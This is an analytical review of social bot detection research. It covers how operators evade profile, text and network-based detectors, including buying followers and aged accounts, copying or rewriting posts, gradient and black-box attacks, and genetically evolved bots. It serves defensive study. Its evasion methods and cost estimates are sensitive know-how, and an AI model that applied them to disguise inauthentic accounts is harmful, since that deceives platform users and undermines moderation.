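# Social bot detectors under feature manipulation, and whether cross-modal consistency checks help

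## What a bot detector reads and what an attacker can change

A social bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly. Many bots are harmless and openly automated; Ferrara (2026, first published in 2023) gives news aggregation and customer service as examples in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*. Detection research concentrates on accounts whose operators hide the automation. Cresci (2020) notes in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* that the field has no agreed definition of a bot: computer scientists look at activity and automation, social scientists look at political effects, and a person and a program may run an account together. Cresci cites estimates that bots made up about 15% of active Twitter accounts in 2017 and 11% of Facebook accounts in 2019. Most of the research concerns X and uses its former name, Twitter.

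### One account, from profile to score

An invented account, @petra_on_trails, is 400 days old, has 310 followers, follows 2,900 accounts and has 4,100 posts. Its profile has a picture of a woman on a ridge and a line about hiking in Slovenia. The operator copied 90% of the posts from real hikers, and most of the rest promote a cryptocurrency. The operator also controls 180 of the 310 followers, and those accounts follow one another.

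A detector receives all this as three modalities, or kinds of evidence. *TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a function f(T, P, N) → ŷ, where T is the account's text, P is its properties (the metadata), N is its neighbourhood in the follow network, and ŷ is the predicted label, 0 for human and 1 for bot.

Metadata are the easiest to collect. *BotMoE* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses eight fields: followers, accounts followed, posts, days active, length of the handle, and whether the account is protected, is verified or still has the default picture. The program rescales the numbers so that a follower count in the millions does not outweigh a handle length of 15.

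A language model turns the text of each post into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and similar posts get similar vectors. The detector then averages the vectors. In Petra's case, nine hiking posts pull the average towards ordinary hikers and away from the tenth post.

Many detectors process the links with a graph neural network (GNN). Each layer updates an account's vector by mixing in the vectors of the accounts it links to, so two layers also bring in the neighbours' neighbours. Petra's result therefore depends partly on the data of the 180 sister accounts.

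The last step, fusion, combines the three into one score between 0 and 1. Suppose Petra scores 0.64. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 would treat the account as a bot, but one with a threshold of 0.7 would not. A higher threshold flags fewer humans by mistake but misses more bots. The operator wants to get the score below the threshold while the account keeps promoting the cryptocurrency.

### Types of detector, and how bots adapted

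Researchers usually sort detectors by modality. Feature-based detectors apply a standard classifier, often a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), to hand-picked numbers, mostly from metadata. Text-based detectors analyse posts and profile descriptions. Graph-based detectors treat accounts as nodes and follows as edges.

These names don't always cover everything a detector uses. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) re-implemented 35 detectors and marked what each one used. Six used only features and five used only text. Sixteen used the graph, but always with other data: 14 combined it with both features and text, and two combined it with features only. The graph-based detectors generally performed better, but part of their lead may come from using more types of data.

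Liu and colleagues give the usual history of bot detection in three rounds. Feature-based detectors caught early spam bots, which repeated themselves, so operators began to tamper with metadata. When researchers turned to text, operators padded their bots' timelines with posts stolen from real users. Researchers then turned to graphs, which operators manipulated by building networks of bots.

Cresci's survey, the standard source for this history, describes successive waves of bots. Those before about 2011 had few connections and obvious signs of automation. Bots in the second wave had detailed profiles and often followed one another. The third wave, from 2016, used stolen names and pictures, had many real followers, and posted a few malicious messages among many neutral ones. A classifier that Chao Yang and co-workers had built for the second wave worked well on it but failed on the third.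 Cresci says detectors moved from judging accounts one at a time to looking for suspicious similarity across groups. Among more than 230 published detectors, new group-based ones first outnumbered new ones that judge individual accounts in 2018.

Cresci calls the failure of Yang's classifier anecdotal evidence, but there is also quantitative evidence. In one crowdsourcing experiment, social media users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Platforms removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer. Newer bots clearly escape detection more easily, but it is harder to tell whether their operators were responding to particular detectors, since platforms that delete crude bots will leave the better ones behind in any case. Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that defenders who wait for new bots before building new detectors stay behind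 the attackers. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve synthetic bots and tested existing detectors on them.

### What the attacker knows and may spend

Feature manipulation means changing an account's metadata, text or links so that a detector classifies it as human. The terms for such attacks come from machine-learning security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) distinguishes poisoning, which happens at training time, from evasion, which happens at test time. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the detector's training data, for instance by adding bots labelled as human. In evasion, the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and alters the account it will classify, for instance by changing Petra's profile, posts or links.

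NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, also distinguishes attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the detector's design and parameters, and can calculate which change lowers the score most. A black-box attacker can only try accounts and observe the results, and on a real platform may learn only whether an account is removed. An attacker between these two trains a substitute detector on public data and hopes that whatever fools it also fools the target. Public benchmarks make this easier. Feng and colleagues released code for all 35 detectors along with TwiBot-22, and acknowledged that bot operators might abuse it.

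An attack also needs a budget, which limits how many fields, posts or links may change or how much the changes may cost. Some changes are cheap. In April 2013, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues bought fake followers from three online sellers for between $13 and $19 per thousand (*Fame for sale*, 2015). A reported attack means little without its budget, because any detector fails if the attacker may replace the whole account with a copy of a human one. The account must also keep its function, because the operator gains nothing by evading the detector if Petra can never mention cryptocurrency again.

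### What is free, what is slow and what is on record

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, assumes an attacker who can set any profile field and generate any text but cannot rewrite the platform's history. On that basis the contents of an account fall into three groups:

- **Set freely:** the name, handle, biography, picture and location, the wording of posts, and the choice of whom to follow.
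- **Accrues slowly:** followers, total posts, likes given, and the number of lists on which other users have placed the account. An operator can influence these, but they take time or other people's cooperation.
- **Recorded by the platform:** the creation date and the log of when the account posted and followed. Nobody outside the company can edit these.

*MGTAB* (Shi, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) chose 20 profile fields for a Twitter dataset by information gain, which measures how much knowing a field reduces uncertainty about the label. An attacker can set 13 of them at will, including the length of the biography, the colour of the sidebar and the number of accounts followed. Five others build up slowly, and only the creation date and verified status depend on the platform's records.

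The fields that are hardest to fake are not always the most useful. In MGTAB, the ratio of followers to accounts followed had an information gain of 0.39 bits and list memberships had 0.33, while the creation date had only 0.03. But in the 2,432 Twitter accounts that Katyal studied, account age was the most important feature in the combined classifier. The creation date is hard to fake, but it helps a detector only where bot accounts are newer than human accounts.

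An attacker with money can also change features that are otherwise hard to change. Followers are for sale, as the 2013 purchases showed, and so are old accounts, whose creation dates are accurate but reflect someone else's history. Verified status was a strong sign of a human in Katyal's data, which date from 2017 and 2018, but X began selling verification in late 2022. A stolen account has a complete and genuine history, though Katyal suggests that it may still show a break in behaviour, such as six years of hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political posts.

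### The four benchmarks

Most of the experiments use one or more of four Twitter datasets.

| Benchmark | Labelled accounts | Date | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 1,950 human, 3,351 bot | Collected December 2012 to April 2013 | Humans passed a CAPTCHA or a check by two sociologists; researchers bought the bots |
| TwiBot-20 | 5,237 human, 6,589 bot | Collected July to September 2020 | Mainly crowd workers; verified accounts count as human |
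| TwiBot-22 | 860,057 human, 139,943 bot | Collected January to March 2022 | Experts labelled 1,000 accounts; models extended the labels to the rest |
| MGTAB | 7,451 human, 2,748 bot | Published January 2023 | Majority vote of nine experts on each account |

Cresci-15 is the easiest dataset. Its bots are all fake followers, which sellers create in bulk to inflate a customer's follower count. These accounts rarely have to converse. The best of the 35 detectors in the TwiBot-22 comparison reached 98.4% accuracy on Cresci-15 and 79.7% on TwiBot-22.

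TwiBot-20 starts from seed accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport and expands along follow links. It also includes about 218,000 unlabelled accounts, which fill in the network around the labelled ones. TwiBot-22 adds likes, mentions, retweets and other connections, for a total of 14 types of relation. MGTAB has seven types of relation and about 400,000 unlabelled accounts, but its origin is narrower, because all 100 of its seed accounts were taking part in the debate over Japan's release of nuclear wastewater.

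Cresci-15, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 predate both ChatGPT and paid verification, and some of the TwiBot labels are wrong. A detector's score on one of these datasets measures how well it matches the labellers' judgments of which accounts were bots when the data was collected.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Katyal tested a random forest on 730 accounts that were not in its training data. The model used only account metadata, and the results below are for a threshold of 0.5.

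| | Classified as human | Classified as bot |
|---|---|---|
| Actual humans (416) | 402 | 14 |
| Actual bots (314) | 37 | 277 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that the detector classified correctly, (402 + 277) / 730, or 93.0%. Precision is the share of accounts it labeled as bots that were bots, 277 / 291, or 95.2%. Recall is the share of actual bots that it found, 277 / 314, or 88.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), or 0.916 here. It is low if either number is low, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by labeling every account a bot.

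Accuracy is easier to inflate when bots are rare. On the full TwiBot-22 dataset, a program that called every account human would be 86% accurate and would find no bots. EvolveBot, an older detector in the TwiBot-22 comparison, is a less extreme published example, with an accuracy of 71.1% and an F1 of 0.141 on that dataset.

Both measures depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Katyal's test set contains 314 × 416 = 130,624 pairs of one bot and one human. The AUC of 0.981 means that the detector scored the human higher in about 2,500 of those pairs. An attack can push many bots below a fixed threshold and still leave most of them scoring above the humans. Recall then falls sharply while AUC barely changes, and recall is the relevant measure for a platform that acts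 on a fixed threshold.

### More evidence, or evidence that agrees?

A detector that uses all three modalities (profile, posts and links) should resist manipulation better than a detector that uses only one, for two reasons. If an operator disguises the profile, the posts and links may still expose the account. The altered profile may also no longer fit the posts and links, and that mismatch could itself expose the account. The consistency check is based on this second reason. It measures whether an account's modalities agree, and the detector uses the result in its decision.

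Suppose a detector scores an account's metadata, text and links separately, then averages the three. One account scores 0.5 on all three. Another scores 0.5 on metadata, 0.1 on text and 0.9 on links, because its posts look innocent but its followers look highly suspicious. Both accounts average 0.5, so the average doesn't distinguish them. A consistency check would also measure the gap of 0.8 between the second account's text and link scores.

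There is already some evidence that detectors benefit from more information, at least on accounts the researchers did not alter. Feng and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system, on BotRGCN, a GNN detector that reads all three modalities. Without its graph component, its F1 on TwiBot-22 fell from 0.575 to 0.412. This result measures the effect of an extra modality, not of checking whether modalities agree. BotMoE combines three modalities and measures their consistency in the same layer, so comparing it with a text-only detector mixes the two effects. Separating them requires an ablation that keeps every modality and removes only the measure of agreement, preferably on accounts that someone has deliberately altered.

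The questions are whether adding modalities helps against manipulation, whether checking their agreement helps further, and whether the two approaches differ in practice. They may not, because a flexible classifier with access to all three modalities can learn that hikers' posts and a cryptocurrency botnet rarely go together. A separate consistency check might then add very little.

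## Faking profile metadata, and why relying on one kind of evidence fails

Profile metadata are mostly numbers, so the effect of changing them on a detector's score is easy to calculate. This example uses three features of the invented account @petra_on_trails: its age (400 days), its followers (310), and the ratio of accounts it follows to followers (2,900 / 310, or about 9.4). Detectors often standardise such features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose each of Petra's values is two standard deviations from the human average, in the direction typical of bots, and therefore adds 2 to a bot score. The total is 6, so a detector that flags accounts scoring above 3 would flag this one.

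If the operator moves one feature to the human average, the score falls to 4 and the detector still flags Petra. A second change lowers the score to 2, and Petra passes as human. A detector that used only one of the three features would need a lower threshold, such as 1, to flag Petra at all, and a single change would defeat it.

More features therefore help only if the operator has to fake them separately. Petra's operator could buy 2,590 followers, which would raise the follower count to 2,900 and lower the ratio to 1. If both values are normal for a human, that one purchase reduces the score by 4 points, to 2.

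### What a feature costs to fake

The idea that a feature is only as robust as it is expensive to fake comes from research on Twitter spam. *Die Free or Live Hard?* (2011) analysed the ways in which spammers evaded detectors and proposed features that would be harder to evade. Yang, Harkreader and Gu, in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, the longer journal version, defined the robustness of a feature F as

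R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

where C is the spammer's cost of evading the feature and P is the profit from the spamming that evasion makes possible. A feature is robust if evading it costs more than the account can earn.

Spammers can fake their ratio of accounts followed to followers, for example, by buying followers. A spammer who wants to follow 2,000 accounts and keep the ratio at 1 needs 2,000 followers. Yang and his co-authors found eight websites that sold followers for between 0.49 and 4.9 cents each, so 2,000 would cost between $10 and $98. They estimated the cost at about $50. At that price, evasion is profitable if each followed account is worth more than 2.5 cents to the spammer.

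Yang and colleagues rated 25 features in this way as low, medium or high. They rated follower counts and post counts low. They rated the ratio medium, which is hard to reconcile with their own $50 estimate. Account age was the only profile feature they rated high. Faking it requires obtaining an old account, which they considered expensive. One account with about 1,390 followers had attracted a bid of $1,550, whereas the same number of followers would have cost at most $68 from the websites. The other three features rated high depend on network links.

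Yang and colleagues also rebuilt four published detectors and ran them on 2,060 confirmed spammers to look for signs that spammers were already evading detection. The best detector missed about a quarter of them and the worst about 40%. The missed spammers had follower and post counts closer to those of ordinary accounts than to those of other spammers. Yang and colleagues concluded that spammers were buying followers and posting more to blend in. The websites that sell followers make this plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. All four detectors used follower counts or ratios, so they would miss spammers with ordinary values whether or not those spammers had bought followers.

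Adding ten new features raised a random forest's detection rate for spammers from 73.7% to 84.8% and lowered its false positive rate from 1.3% to 0.4%. Nobody attacked the new features in this experiment, so their robustness ratings are estimates. These estimates also depend on market prices and spammers' methods, both of which change. The same team's classifier later failed on Cresci's third wave of bots.

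A feature with a high robustness rating may still be uninformative. One highly rated new feature compares the number of accounts a user follows with the median follower count of those accounts. For a spammer to fake it, about half of the accounts it follows would have to be popular. But the feature ranked 16th or 17th out of 18 on all three measures of usefulness that Yang and colleagues tried.

### Attacks with a price list

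Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) tested the idea of feature cost experimentally in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. They argued that researchers had wrongly borrowed their limit on attacks from image recognition, where a change must be too small for a person to notice. It makes little sense to ask whether a change from 310 to 400 followers is noticeable, because the operator is limited by what the change costs.

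One of their three datasets contained about 3,400 Twitter accounts with 19 numeric features. They used darknet prices to estimate the cost of changing four of these features. Likes per tweet and retweets per tweet came to 2.5 cents each, and the number of tweets and the number of replies came to $2 each. The attacker has black-box access to the detector and can get a score for any profile. Starting from the original account, the search tries changing one feature at a time, keeps the change that lowers the bot score most per dollar, and repeats until the detector's classification flips or the money runs out.

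With a budget of $1,000 per account, the attack succeeded on 80.2% of the accounts that the detector had classified correctly, averaged over three types of model. A budget of $10,000 raised this to 85.4%, and an unlimited budget to 87.0%. The rate fell to 21.6% when the attack could cost no more than the account was worth. The researchers used an account's follower count as its value, in effect a dollar per follower. Yang and colleagues found lower follower prices, so even fewer attacks would break even at market prices.

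Kireev and colleagues then trained the detectors with the changeable features set to zero. Accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, compared with 56.6% for random guessing. With those features included, an attacker with $1,000 to spend had evaded the detector four times out of five. Dropping them was the best defence on this dataset, and the researchers did not test their more elaborate defences on it because there was nothing left to gain. Dropping features works only if the remaining ones are informative and the attacker cannot change them too.

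An earlier paper with the same general approach, *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018), comes closer to the Petra example. Its target was a linear Twitter-bot detector whose workings the attacker knew, and attacks were measured by the number of changes they made. Under those conditions, a search can guarantee that it has found the evasion with the fewest changes, so the defender learns the minimum that any attacker needs. When a search without this guarantee finds an evasion, it shows only that an attacker needs no more than that many changes. If it finds nothing, it may still have missed an evasion that takes few changes.

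### BotSSCL: few successes, and an incomplete search

*BotSSCL* (Akhtar, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2024) reported much lower success rates. Its detector uses 33 profile features, the text of up to 200 posts, 29 statistics about the posts (such as average likes) and seven measures of timing. It converts each of these four groups into a vector of the same length, then joins the vectors.

During training, BotSSCL makes a damaged copy of each account by replacing 60% of its values with values from other accounts. This contrastive training teaches a neural network to give each account and its damaged copy similar vectors, and to give different accounts different vectors. A simple classifier then uses these vectors to separate bots from humans. On the Gilani dataset, which Akhtar and colleagues chose because its bots closely resemble humans, BotSSCL reached an F1 of 79%.

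The robustness test assumed a black-box attacker with about $1,000 to spend on 1,000 fake or stolen accounts. A program called URET started from 200 accounts, 100 bots and 100 humans, and searched for profile changes that would flip the detector's classification. It could change seven features within fixed ranges. For instance, it could set the follower count anywhere from 0 to 1,000, because the attacker could make all 1,000 purchased accounts follow the bot.

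| What the search could change | Successes out of 200 | Rate | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User metadata: followers, accounts followed | 1 | 0.5% | about 10 hours |
| Tweet metadata: average words, likes and retweets | 5 | 2.5% | about 9 hours |
| Timing: most posts in an hour, most in a day | 25 | 12.5% | about 3 hours |
| All seven features | 8 | 4.0% | about 19.5 hours |

The figure for all seven features is too low. An attacker who can change all seven can also change only the timing, so every attack that succeeds in the third row would also succeed in the fourth. The true rate must therefore be at least 12.5%, and the search missed at least 17 successes.

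The search could not have tried every combination of all seven features, although Akhtar and colleagues describe it as brute force. Counting only whole numbers within the permitted ranges, the two timing features have about 20,000 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but all seven have more than 10^17 for each account. The 4.0% therefore depends as much on the search program as on the detector. A second run with 300 accounts had the same problem, with a success rate of 10.6% for the timing features and 4.0% for all seven.

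The 0.5% figure for user metadata is more believable as a measure of that attack, since the two features it changed have only about a million combinations. But the attack was narrow. It left the other 31 profile features unchanged, including account age and verified status, even though the assumed attacker could buy stolen accounts with long histories. The detector also used posts and timing, and its training with damaged copies may have kept it from depending on a few values.

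Two other details make the rates hard to interpret. The 200 starting accounts include 100 humans, and an operator gains nothing by making a human look like a bot. If all 25 timing successes were bots, a quarter of the bots escaped detection, but if most were humans, the threat is much smaller. Akhtar and colleagues also ran the search only against their own detector, BotSSCL, so the experiment does not show whether it is harder to fool than others.

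They play down the timing result, arguing that a bot that posts at a human pace cannot make a topic trend. That is reasonable, but it applies only to bots meant to make topics trend. Petra, with one cryptocurrency post in ten, could slow down without losing much. In a small separate trial, they had ChatGPT rewrite posts from 20 bots, and one got past the detector, after 193 prompts.

### Following the gradient

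A white-box attacker does not need trial and error to find out which changes matter. The standard tool is the gradient, which gives the change in the detector's error for a small change in each input. The fast gradient sign method, originally designed for images, moves every input one small step in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the account's list of features, y is its true label, L is the detector's error and ε is the size of the step. The step uses only the sign of each gradient, so every feature moves by the same amount.

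On Petra's three-feature detector, a step of 1.1 lowers each contribution from 2 to 0.9 and the total from 6 to 2.7. Petra passes, although none of the features has reached the human average. The method becomes more powerful with more inputs. With 300 inputs of equal weight, the attacker could remove the same 3.3 points by moving each one by 0.011 standard deviations. This attack would be enormous under a budget that counts changed features but tiny under one that limits the size of each change.

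In *Social bot detection on Twitter*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) adapted the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) to account attributes and called the result Attribute Random Iteration-FGSM (ARI-FGSM). They tested it against five detectors on two datasets. The attack's lowest success rate was 86.23% when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and 45.86% without that knowledge. Adversarial training, in which the detector learns from altered accounts with their correct labels, improved robustness by up to 86.98%.

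These results show that the detectors' scores are very sensitive to their inputs. It is less certain that a bot operator could make the same changes to a real account. A gradient step can give an account 812.4 followers or change its creation date, which no operator can do. Kireev and colleagues point out that several earlier gradient attacks on tables of features could not guarantee a feasible result. Their own search succeeded more often and at lower cost than a gradient attack they had adapted to respect costs, although only the gradient attack had access to the detector's internals.

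### Why success ranges from 0.5% to over 86%

| Attack | Access to the detector | Permitted changes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and colleagues | Queries | Followers and accounts followed, 0 to 1,000 each | 0.5% |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Queries | Seven features within fixed ranges | 4.0% |
| Kireev and colleagues | Queries that return a score | Features with a price, if the attack pays for itself | 21.6% |
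| Kireev and colleagues | Queries that return a score | Features with a price, up to $1,000 | 80.2% |
| ARI-FGSM | Black-box | Account attributes | at least 45.9% |
| ARI-FGSM | White-box | Account attributes | at least 86.2% |

The studies in this table used different detectors, accounts and attackers, and they count success differently. Kireev and colleagues leave out accounts that the detector had already misclassified, while Akhtar and colleagues divide by all 200. The table therefore doesn't show that BotSSCL is over 100 times as robust as the detectors that ARI-FGSM defeated. Comparisons within a single study are more informative because fewer things change at once.

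The search method alone can change the number of successes by a factor of three. In BotSSCL's test, the program found 25 successes when it searched only timing and 8 when it searched everything. The method matters much less where the search is easy. Kireev and colleagues tried four rules for choosing the next change, and with a $1,000 budget, all four had success rates between 77.6% and 80.4%.

ARI-FGSM's lowest success rate fell from 86% to 46% when the attacker could not see inside the detector. Real operators usually cannot see inside it either, but they may be able to train a substitute and practise on that. *RoBCtrl* (2025), an attack on network links, assumes that the attacker can collect enough data to do so, including posts, metadata and friendships across the network and labels for some users. Real operators may still have less access than the black-box attackers in these experiments,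 since no platform returns a score for thousands of trial profiles.

The permitted changes matter at least as much. The same search against the same detectors succeeded 80% of the time with a budget of $1,000 per account, but only 22% of the time when the attack had to pay for itself. Raising the budget above $1,000 helped little. The 22% figure is probably more relevant to an operator who runs thousands of accounts for profit, while a government that wants a few convincing accounts may succeed 80% of the time or more.

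### When the attacker changes only the text

All of these attacks alter numbers about an account or its posts. Katyal instead asked how well a detector can do with the remaining evidence if language models make text worthless.

He compared three sets of features on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The account-history set has 24 features, including account age, followers, posts per day, profile completeness and handle structure. The content set has 12 features from the biography and one sample post, such as length and the number of links, hashtags and mentions. The third set combines the two. In five-fold cross-validation, where each account serves once as test data, a random forest reached an AUC of 0.977 with account history, 0.830 with content and 0.981 with both.

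Katyal then trained each model once on 70% of the accounts and disguised the text of the bots among the remaining 730 accounts. In the milder attack, a program rewrote the bots' posts without using a language model. It gave them about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts, and removed long runs of capitals and repeated exclamation marks. In the stronger attack, he left the text alone and replaced the bots' content values with values from human accounts. The AUCs were as follows.

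| Attack on the bots' text | Content only | Account history only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.842 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Rewriting every post | 0.785 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Replacing every content value | 0.466 | 0.981 | 0.978 |

The account-history model never uses the text, so its score cannot change. The combined model loses only 0.006 when every piece of text evidence is false, even though it has no consistency check. It is an ordinary random forest of 300 trees, and its 12 most important features all come from account history, so most of the trees' decisions stay the same.

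An AUC of 0.466 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which is also what a detector would score if it could not tell bots from humans. Here, the detector rated the human as more bot-like than the bot in about 70,000 of the 130,624 bot–human pairs. The disguised bots may have looked slightly more human than the real humans because their borrowed values came from humans in the training data. The forest had already learned to treat those values as human, but it had not been trained on the humans in the test set.

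Part of the gap between 0.466 and 0.5 may also be chance. With 314 bots and 416 humans, the AUC of a classifier that guesses at random typically varies by about 0.02 in either direction, so 0.466 is too close to 0.5 to be sure that the detector does worse than guessing. Reversing the scores wouldn't help a defender either, because it would raise the AUC to 0.534 on disguised bots but lower it from 0.842 to 0.158 on bots with their original text.

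The damage is easier to see at a fixed threshold, where the content model's F1 fell from 0.731 to 0.111. Given the number of false alarms Katyal reports, this implies that the model went from catching about 210 of the 314 bots to about 20. The combined model's F1 fell from 0.930 to 0.908, which amounts to about a dozen more missed bots.

The combined model withstood the stronger attack because it relied mostly on evidence that Katyal had not altered. It scored slightly lower (0.978) than account history alone (0.981). Adding text raised the score by about 0.003 when the text was genuine and lowered it by about 0.003 when it was false. These results therefore don't prove that combining kinds of evidence protects a detector.

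Adding text helped more for accounts with few posts. It raised the AUC from 0.957 to 0.966 in the quarter of the test set with the fewest posts, and from 0.979 to 0.980 in the most active quarter. Katyal describes the combined and account-history models as statistically indistinguishable, but his significance test gives p = 0.008 for the difference, so the gain is probably real, though very small.

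His content features are also weak text evidence, since counting the hashtags in one post is far cruder than having a language model analyse 200 posts. A stronger text model would have started above 0.842, and a combined detector would probably have relied on it more. That detector would then have gained more from genuine text and lost more to false text.

### Why metadata alone is not safe either

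Katyal attacked only the text. If an operator disguised the metadata instead, most of the combined model's trees would split on false values, and the model would have to rely on content features, which score 0.842 at best. Other researchers disguised the metadata used by SGBot, a metadata-based detector, and cut its score to 35.93%. The section on measuring agreement inside a single neural network describes that test.

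Some of the account-history features are easy to fake. Three of the five most important ones depend on how many accounts the user follows, which any operator can choose. The averages in Katyal's data correspond to a typical human following roughly 400 accounts and a typical bot following 18. A bot could follow enough accounts to match the typical human in a few days, for free.

He did test removing the five of these features that concern followers and accounts followed, and the AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.975. But he retrained the model for that test, so it could learn to rely on other features. An attacker who fakes these features gives the defender no chance to retrain, so the existing model keeps treating the false values as genuine, as the combined model did with the text.

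The data make the task look easier than it is now. They date from 2017 and 2018, and 46% of the human accounts were verified, a far higher share than on Twitter as a whole at the time. About 1% of the bots were verified. The typical human account had nearly 10,000 followers, while the typical bot had about 175. A classifier that separates prominent people from bots may do much worse on ordinary users with a few hundred followers. Katyal could not check this properly because his second dataset, a sample of 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, had no labels.

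Paid verification weakens the result further. A bot operator can now buy the badge, and a model trained on the older data would still treat it as evidence that the account is human. Katyal says current detectors should rely on the badge less, but he had no recent labelled data to measure how useful it still is.

Aged accounts are a bigger problem because buying one changes many features at once. An operator who buys a seven-year-old account gets its creation date, posts, followers and list memberships. Daily rates, such as posts per day, also look normal because the activity and the age are both genuine. In the Petra example, this one purchase could bring all three features to the human average and lower the score from 6 to 0. Operators can get the same result by creating accounts and building up ordinary activity on them for years, a case that Katyal also leaves outside his threat model.

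The price of old accounts limits how widely operators can use them. Yang and colleagues recorded a bid of $1,550 for a single established account. At that price, replacing all 181 accounts in Petra's network (Petra and the 180 sister accounts) would cost about $280,000. At the $1 per account that Akhtar and colleagues assumed for a bulk purchase, it would cost $181. Both figures are rough, and the higher one is more than ten years old, but they suggest that account age and history still protect better against large, cheap networks than against an operator who needs only a few good accounts.

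Many researchers still treat metadata as the dependable part of a profile. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026), for example, focuses its attacks on text, on the grounds that metadata are relatively static and hard to fake. This is true of the creation date but of few other fields, and an operator can get around the date by switching to an older account.

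## Rewriting and borrowing posts

An operator can make a bot's timeline look human by filling it with posts copied from real people, or by having a program rewrite the bot's own posts. Copying works because many text detectors reduce a whole timeline to one vector before classifying the account.

### From ten posts to one vector

Detectors commonly average the vectors of individual posts. *BotTriNet* (Wu, Ye and Man, 2023) builds those vectors by averaging word vectors, while *BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) gets them from the language model RoBERTa. *RoGBot* (2025) uses a similar model, BERT, and takes either the average or the maximum of the post vectors.

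Suppose a post's vector has only two numbers, one for outdoor content and one for money. Petra's nine copied hiking posts are each (1, 0) and her cryptocurrency post is (0, 1), so the average is (0.9, 0.1). A detector that flags money values above 0.3 would flag the cryptocurrency post alone, but it passes the account's average. Three copied posts would be enough to hide one cryptocurrency post from this detector. In general, if m of an account's n posts are suspicious, the average moves m/n of the way from ordinary posts to suspicious ones.

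Averaging weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. If real hikers almost never had money values above 0.05, a classifier could learn to flag an account with a value of 0.1. But a real hiker who writes about savings in one post out of ten has the same average as Petra, and no threshold on that average can separate the two.

Taking the maximum of each number gives (1, 1), which preserves the full signal from the cryptocurrency post. But the hiker with savings also gets (1, 1). Long timelines make this problem worse, since most people with 200 posts have mentioned money at least once. Attention instead takes a weighted average, with weights the model learns. If the cryptocurrency post got 60% of the weight, the result would be (0.4, 0.6) and the detector would flag the account. *MSM-BD* (2025) applies attention across an account's posts. This helps only if the model can tell which post should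 get more weight. *BIC* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2022) looks for inconsistency between the posts themselves, which is covered in the section on measuring agreement inside a single neural network.

Wu and colleagues kept the average but changed the post vectors first. Their network takes an account's average vector a, one of that account's posts p, and a post n from an account with the opposite label. Training reduces

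loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.5)

where d is the distance between two vectors after the network has transformed them. The loss reaches zero once n is at least 0.5 further from a than p is. On Cresci-17, a 2017 Twitter dataset of spambots and fake followers, this raised accuracy from 82.6% to 96.2%. It cannot separate a stolen post from the original, however, because identical text always gets an identical vector. If Petra's hiking posts also appear in real hikers' timelines, training pulls the same vector in two directions.

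Bots that borrowed posts also often evaded detection on a real platform. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014) describes an experiment with 120 bots, of which Twitter suspended only 38 in 30 days. Among the bots created early in the experiment, Twitter suspended few that reposted other people's tweets. It suspended later accounts more often, probably because it had noticed that many new accounts came from the same block of internet addresses. A bot's survival therefore depended only partly on what it posted.

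A search for duplicates can link an exact copy to the original post if the original is still on the platform. Rewriting the copy removes the exact match.

### Evolving a sequence of actions

Operators can also imitate the order in which people tweet, reply and retweet. In their 2019 study, Cresci and colleagues used only this order and ignored the wording of posts. They wrote each account's last 2,000 actions as a string called digital DNA, with one letter each for tweets, replies and retweets. Bots that follow the same program tend to share longer stretches of it than humans do. For any group of accounts, the researchers could plot the length of the longest stretch shared by at least two accounts, at least three, and so on. One of the team's earlier detectors used this curve to find groups of bots.

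The genetic algorithm GenBot modified a group of bots to match the curve of 3,474 human accounts. It began with 30 identical groups. In each generation, it changed random letters, spliced strings together and swapped accounts between groups, keeping changes that brought a group's curve closer to the human one. After 20,000 generations, the area under the bots' curve was within 3% of the human figure. Earlier methods, which resampled real users' actions, had reached at most about half the human figure.

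The detector had caught 86% of ordinary spambots without flagging any humans. It caught only 21% of the evolved bots and wrongly flagged 20% of the humans mixed in with them, so its F1 fell from 0.923 to 0.298. A second detector, which analysed the content of posts, had an F1 of 0.435 on ordinary bots and 0.480 on the evolved ones. Cresci and colleagues count it among the detectors that failed, but since it did no better on ordinary bots, its low score seems due more to the detector's weakness than to the evolved bots' disguise.

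Cresci and colleagues argued that defenders should evolve such bots themselves and look for weaknesses before operators did. They found one in the entropy of each account's string, which measures how evenly the account spreads its actions over the three types. An account that uses all three equally often has a normalised entropy of 1, and one with a 60/30/10 split has about 0.82. Human accounts averaged 0.8, while the evolved bots averaged almost exactly 1. GenBot had optimised only the similarity between accounts, so nothing kept each account's own habits realistic.

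The researchers suggested adding entropy to existing detectors but did not test a detector that used it. An operator who knew about the new check could also add entropy to the algorithm's target. The bots would then have to match two measures at once, which is harder, but the researchers did not test how much harder.

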